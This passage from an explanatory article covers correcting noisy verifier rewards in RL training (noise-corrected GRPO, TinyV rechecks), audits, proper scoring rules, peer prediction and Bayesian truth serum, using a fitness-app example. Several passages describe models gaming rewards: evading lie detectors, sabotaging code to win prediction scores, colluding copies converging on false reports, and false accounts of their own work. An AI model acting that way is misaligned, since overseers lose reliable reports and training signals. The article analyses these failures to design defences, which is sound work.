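In the example, these weights are 0.2 for accepted answers and −0.8 for rejected ones. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70, which is −J. On average, training directly lowers the probability of wrong answers and has no direct effect on right ones. Right answers still become more likely, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The method never divides by J, so a small J does not inflate the noise.

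This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the uncorrected reward already gives the right average direction of training when errors are random. The forward weights are the verifier's 1 and 0 with 0.8 subtracted from both, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change that direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant matters in practice because real training uses small batches, penalises drift from the original model and limits the size of each update.

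### Why group normalisation can cancel the correction

The way GRPO calculates advantages removes any correction that merely shifts and stretches the rewards.

Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight answers. The uncorrected rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29. After the backward correction, the mean is 0.393 and the standard deviation is 0.692. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of 0.893/0.692, which is again 1.29, so the model would learn the same thing from the corrected rewards as from the uncorrected ones.

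Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation. For the backward correction, they compare each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, then divide the difference by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights without subtracting a group average.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) similarly finds that correcting the reward is enough for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, to recover the average update that a perfect verifier would give. Ordinary GRPO needs a second adjustment because errors also change the standard deviation. The paper reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

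### Estimating the false negative rate by rechecking

A rule-based checker supplies the rewards, but its error rates change as the model learns. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate its false negative rate during training by having a small language model called TinyV recheck a random 10% of the answers that the checker rejected.

A training step in their experiments has 1,024 answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 and rejects 624. TinyV rechecks about 62 of the rejected answers and judges 10 of them to be right (invented counts). Since it saw a tenth of the rejections, the checker probably rejected about 100 right answers in all. The estimated false negative rate is

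100 / (100 + 400) = 20%

The algorithm then blends this figure with earlier estimates, giving the new one a weight of 10%.

The calculation assumes that every answer the checker accepted was right and that TinyV makes no mistakes. If TinyV also approved 5% of the 524 answers that were truly wrong, the estimate would rise to about 24%.

### What the experiments found

Cai and colleagues trained four small models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of problems that each model solved on a single attempt.

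| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with rechecks | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Checker with rechecks and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

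The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When models had eight attempts at each problem, however, the plain checker was slightly ahead for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama. Rechecking alone, which restored the reward to answers that TinyV approved, lowered the score of three of the four models, so some of the rejections that TinyV overturned may have been correct.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting the errors, because the corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual normalisation, which by itself changes how a model learns. In a separate experiment, the researchers added errors to accurate rewards and compared five conditions, but none combined uncorrected rewards with the new normalisation.

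Two other results suggest that the change in normalisation matters. Llama lost much of its general ability when it trained on uncorrected rewards with a J of 0.70. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, the score stayed near 74%. Random errors at that level should slow learning rather than damage unrelated skills, so the uncorrected run may have been unstable.

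In the other experiment, the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. The smaller Qwen model fell to 17.6% with uncorrected rewards, below where it started, and reached 31.2% and 31.9% with the two corrections. As defined, both corrections apply the same rates to every answer. They therefore could not have removed the bias against particular formats, so something else about the corrected training must have helped.

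### Where correction fails

When J is close to 0, the formula divides by a very small number. If a wristband counts 55% of active users and 50% of idle users as active, J is 0.05. Each "active" label becomes +10 and each "idle" label −10, although the true value is always 0 or 1. The app would need about 400 times as many sends as with perfect labels to tell which of its two messages works better. At J = 0, the labels don't depend on whether users are active, so the true reward can't be recovered from them.

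Using the wrong error rates is a more common problem. Cai and colleagues tested this by giving their methods false positive and false negative rates up to 10 percentage points away from the true ones. The backward correction worked well enough when the rates were too low but got worse when they were too high, because it then divided by too small a number. The forward correction's performance hardly changed.

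These tests used the same wrong rates for every answer, which cannot change the order of the rewards, but rates that are wrong for only one action can change it. If the designer believes the wristband recognises 80% of rides when it recognises only 60%, the corrected result for B is 0.275/0.75 = 37%, and the app goes back to sending A.

The validation sample of 70 rides put the true positive rate for cycling between 49% and 71%, so the corrected result for B could be between 42% and 63%. B stays ahead of A's 40% throughout that range, but by only two points at the low end, and A's result is uncertain too. A smaller sample would not have been enough to show which message was better.

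The error rates for a message also depend on which activity people choose in response. Suppose a third of the users who exercise after B go for a walk instead of a ride. The wristband then recognises 70% of all those who exercise after B, and the app records 37.5% of all B users as active. Correcting this with the rate for cycling gives 59%, above the true 50%. A designer should measure the error rate after each message, since people may not choose the activity it suggests.

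Correction works worst when training changes the error rates. When users get message C, the suggestion to tidy the kitchen, the wristband records 45% of them as active, but only 10% go for a walk. Correcting with the 5% false positive rate from before the designer added C gives (0.45 − 0.05)/0.85 = 47%. The correction gives the true 10% only if it uses C's own false positive rate of 40%.

The app can keep separate rates for three messages, but a language model has no such short list of actions. It may learn a phrase that the verifier accepts but rarely appeared when the designer measured the rates. Cai and colleagues show that the bias left after correction depends on how strongly the verifier's errors are associated with features that training can make more common. They recommend improving the verifier as well if superficial cues predict its verdict.

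### Audits and penalties

Correcting the reward assumes that error rates stay constant, but people who gain from false reports can change how often they make them. Another approach is to remove that gain.

Suppose a false claim of exercise earns a user an amount *g*. The company audits a random share *a* of claims, and each audit reveals the truth. A user whom it catches loses *g* and also pays a penalty *F*. On average, a false claim then earns

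(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *F*

An honest report of no exercise earns 0. Honesty pays at least as well as lying when the expression is 0 or less, which means

*a* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

With a discount of $2 and a penalty of $18, the company has to audit 2/(2 + 18), or 10%, of claims. With no penalty it would have to audit all of them, because a user caught making a false claim would be no worse off than if they hadn't made it. Few apps could fine a user $18, but an app could withhold the user's next nine discounts.

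The condition depends on the audit rate users expect. If they think the company audits 2% of claims, a true rate of 10% will not deter them. If audits detect only half of the lies they examine, the company must also audit 20% of claims instead of 10%.

False accusations are harder to fix, because a measure accurate enough to compare two messages can still be too inaccurate to use for punishment. Suppose the audit only checks the wristband's record. The wristband marks 95% of idle users as idle, so auditing 10.5% of claims would be enough. But it also misses 40% of rides, so a cyclist who truthfully claims the discount would lose 0.105 × 0.40 × $20 = $0.84 on average, which is 42% of the discount's value.

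Random audits can also correct the reward, by the same reasoning as TinyV's rechecks. Of every 1,000 users who received the discount message, 640 reported activity, and 240 of those were lying. An audit of 10% of the claims would find about 24 lies. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 240 lies, and subtracting those from the 640 claims leaves 400 truly active users. This works even if lying follows a pattern, because the company chooses the claims at random. The estimate has an uncertainty of about 90 users either way.

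The same condition applies to a language model. A judge that finds a fault in 30% of failed programs works like an audit with a 30% chance of detection. If an undetected false claim of success earns a reward of 1 and a detected one receives a penalty of *F*, the average reward for a false claim is 0.70 − 0.30 × *F*. The penalty must be at least 2.33 to remove the gain. But such a penalty can also teach a model to avoid detection, as Cundy and Gleave found with lie detectors.

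### Proper scoring rules

An audit checks a claim that is true or false. When the reporter is unsure, the designer can ask for a probability and use a *scoring rule*, which sets the reward for each combination of reported probability and outcome. The rule is *strictly proper* if reporters expect the highest reward only when they report the probability they believe.

A reward equal to the probability reported for the actual outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because exaggerating confidence can raise the average reward. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its program has a 70% chance of passing a hidden test. Its average reward would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it reports 70%, and 0.70 if it reports 100%.

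The *quadratic* rule removes this incentive. If the model reports a probability *q* of passing, its score is

2*q* − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if the program passes

2(1 − *q*) − *q*² − (1 − *q*)² if it fails

A report of 70% now scores 0.58 on average and a report of 100% scores 0.40. If the true belief is *p*, reporting *q* lowers the expected score by 2(*q* − *p*)², which is positive for any misstatement. Two other well-known rules are the *logarithmic* rule, which gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the *spherical* rule, which divides that probability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

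These rules need an outcome that eventually becomes known and that the reporter cannot control. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an admissions committee member who can veto an applicant. A negative rating from that person always matches the outcome because it causes the outcome.

A model that writes a program and predicts whether it will pass can also control the outcome it predicts. It can write a program that is sure to fail and predict failure with certainty, which gets the top score of 1, compared with 0.58 for an honest attempt. The prediction score therefore must not be used to reward the program. Confession training keeps the two rewards separate for the same reason.

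### Peer prediction

Often the outcome never becomes known. For these cases, Miller and colleagues propose scoring each report by how well it predicts another person's report. In their setting, several people review the same product, and each has had a good or bad experience with it.

Paying reviewers only for agreement would not work. In the paper's example, half of all products are high quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time. After a bad experience, a reviewer can work out that the next person still has a 54% chance of a good one. A reviewer paid only for agreement should therefore report a good experience, even though theirs was bad.

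*Peer prediction* instead works as follows:

1. Each reviewer reports a good or a bad experience.
2. The system uses that report to calculate the probability of a good report from another reviewer. This is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one.
3. A proper scoring rule compares the probability with what the other reviewer reported.

With the logarithmic rule, a reviewer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for hiding it. Reviewers don't have to calculate anything themselves if they trust the system to do it correctly. Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

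The assumptions are demanding. Everyone, including the system, must share the same starting beliefs about how common good products are and how often they please people. One person's experience must help predict another's, and reviewers must care only about their scores. Miller and colleagues note that the system can multiply all scores by a constant and honest reporting will remain the best strategy. Larger payments can help outweigh outside interests, but they get expensive. In this example, the system would have to pay about $30 per point to outweigh a $2 benefit from hiding a bad experience.

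Always reporting a good experience is also an equilibrium. If everyone does it, each reviewer scores ln(0.71) = −0.34, while a reviewer who deviates scores ln(0.54) = −0.62. Everyone scores higher than under honesty, which averages −0.63. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes such higher-scoring false equilibria as one of the original method's two main limitations. The other is that the system has to know the shared starting beliefs.

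Later work reduces the first problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that when there are two possible experiences, a suitable scoring rule and a small change to the method can make honesty the best-paying equilibrium. Other methods, which *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses as building blocks, ask each person about two or more items. They pay for the *mutual information* between two people's answers, which is how much one set of answers reveals about the other. Someone who always answers "good" earns nothing because their answers reveal nothing about the other person's. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), uninformative equilibria still exist, but they pay everyone zero.

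Reporters can still collude by all swapping the words "good" and "bad", because their answers then contain as much information as before. *Equilibrium Selection* proves that, for a large class of methods that are not given the reporters' starting beliefs, honesty can never earn a strictly higher reward than the equilibria where everyone swaps labels. Telling which word means what therefore requires outside information.

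Peer prediction is a poor fit for the coaching app, because other users did not see whether a given user went for a walk. It fits better when several raters or judges assess the same answer from a language model. Even then, it rewards any report that helps predict the other judge's report, including a mistake that both make. If two judges both favour answers containing "python", each can score well by reporting its biased verdict.

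Coordinated lying is also easier for models than for people. Strangers who review a product have to find a way to agree on a lie. If copies of one model write all the reports, they share the same weights, so training can move them all together towards the equilibrium with the highest reward.

### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*, which does not need to know people's starting beliefs. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everybody else will answer. The answer earns

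ln(actual share who gave this answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

so an answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose a company asks users whether they have ever falsely reported exercise. Everyone knows that either 40% or 10% of users have, and at first considers the two equally likely. Someone who has lied thinks 40% is more likely and predicts that 34% of users will say yes, while someone who hasn't lied predicts 22%.

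| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| User who has lied | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| User who has not lied | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Both users expect to do best by telling the truth if others do too, and the company doesn't need to know the 40% and 10% figures for this to work.

But respondents must still share the same starting beliefs, and there must be enough of them that one answer barely affects the totals. They must also estimate percentages, which many find difficult, and trust that a score they cannot easily check rewards honesty. Swapping the meanings of yes and no also leaves all the scores unchanged. A user who fears losing a discount by admitting to past lies has more at stake than the score. The method therefore suits an anonymous survey better than a report that decides what each person receives.

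### Simpler choices

A company can often avoid these schemes by paying the same for any answer. If users receive the discount whether they report a walk or an evening on the sofa, they have no financial reason to lie. Reports can still be wrong because users forget, want to look good, or have another reason to lie, such as stopping the reminders.

Leaving reports out of the reward works less well for language models, because training can change a model's reports even when nobody rewards them, as Feng and colleagues found.

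The designer can also combine measures whose errors are independent. Suppose the app counts a user as active only if the user reports exercise and the wristband also detects it. The wristband has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of every 1,000 users who receive the discount message, 320 of the 400 active users pass both tests, as do 12 of the 240 who lie. After the plain message, the counts are 320 and 3. The discount message's false advantage shrinks from 18 percentage points to 0.9.

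A reward that requires both measures misses anyone whom either one misses, so it would still favour walking messages if the wristband overlooks rides. A user who shakes the wristband before claiming the discount also passes both tests.

Finally, the designer can keep one outcome out of the reward and monitor it. Reported activity rose as the app learned to send the discount message, but the wristband's records would have stayed at 35%, so the designer could have seen that something was wrong. Hidden tests can serve the same purpose when training a coding model.

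Such a check loses its value if the designer uses it to choose between systems. Suppose 20 training runs produce equally good models, and random variation in the check has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The top run will typically score nearly three points above the average by luck. Each round of selection favors whatever raises the score, so the designer needs fresh data to judge the selected model.

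### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy to try first | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random classifier error | More data, or the corrected reward if fixed costs or a KL penalty also count | J is close to 0 |
| Classifier error that differs between known actions | A separate correction for each action | The error rates are uncertain or out of date |
| Classifier error that the learner can trigger | A better classifier, with random rechecks throughout training | The recheck has the same weakness |
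| Classifier error in the context | Probabilities instead of labels | The probabilities carry too little information |
| Honest reporting error | A comparison with a reference measure for each message | The reference measure has the same error |
| False report for a payment | The same payment for any answer, or random audits | Users have another reason to lie, or audits miss the lies |
| Rater who exaggerates to steer a model | The pessimistic median | Features of the answers trade off against each other |
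| Model's false account of its own work | A separate reward for honest confessions | The judge cannot check the account |
| Deliberate gaming | Closing the loophole, with an unrewarded check to reveal new ones | The gaming also affects the check |

The wrong remedy can do harm. Penalizing users who honestly overstate their exercise would discourage honest people from reporting without improving their memory.

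Statistical correction can also mislead when people report strategically. After the discount message, 40% of inactive users claimed to be active, and 64% of all users reported activity. The formula correctly gives the share who were active as (0.64 − 0.40)/0.60 = 40%. If the company then doubles the discount and 60% of inactive users lie, reported activity rises to 76%. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.76 − 0.40)/0.60 = 60%. The larger discount would appear to have gotten 200 more people in every thousand to exercise, but its only effect would be that 120 more lied.
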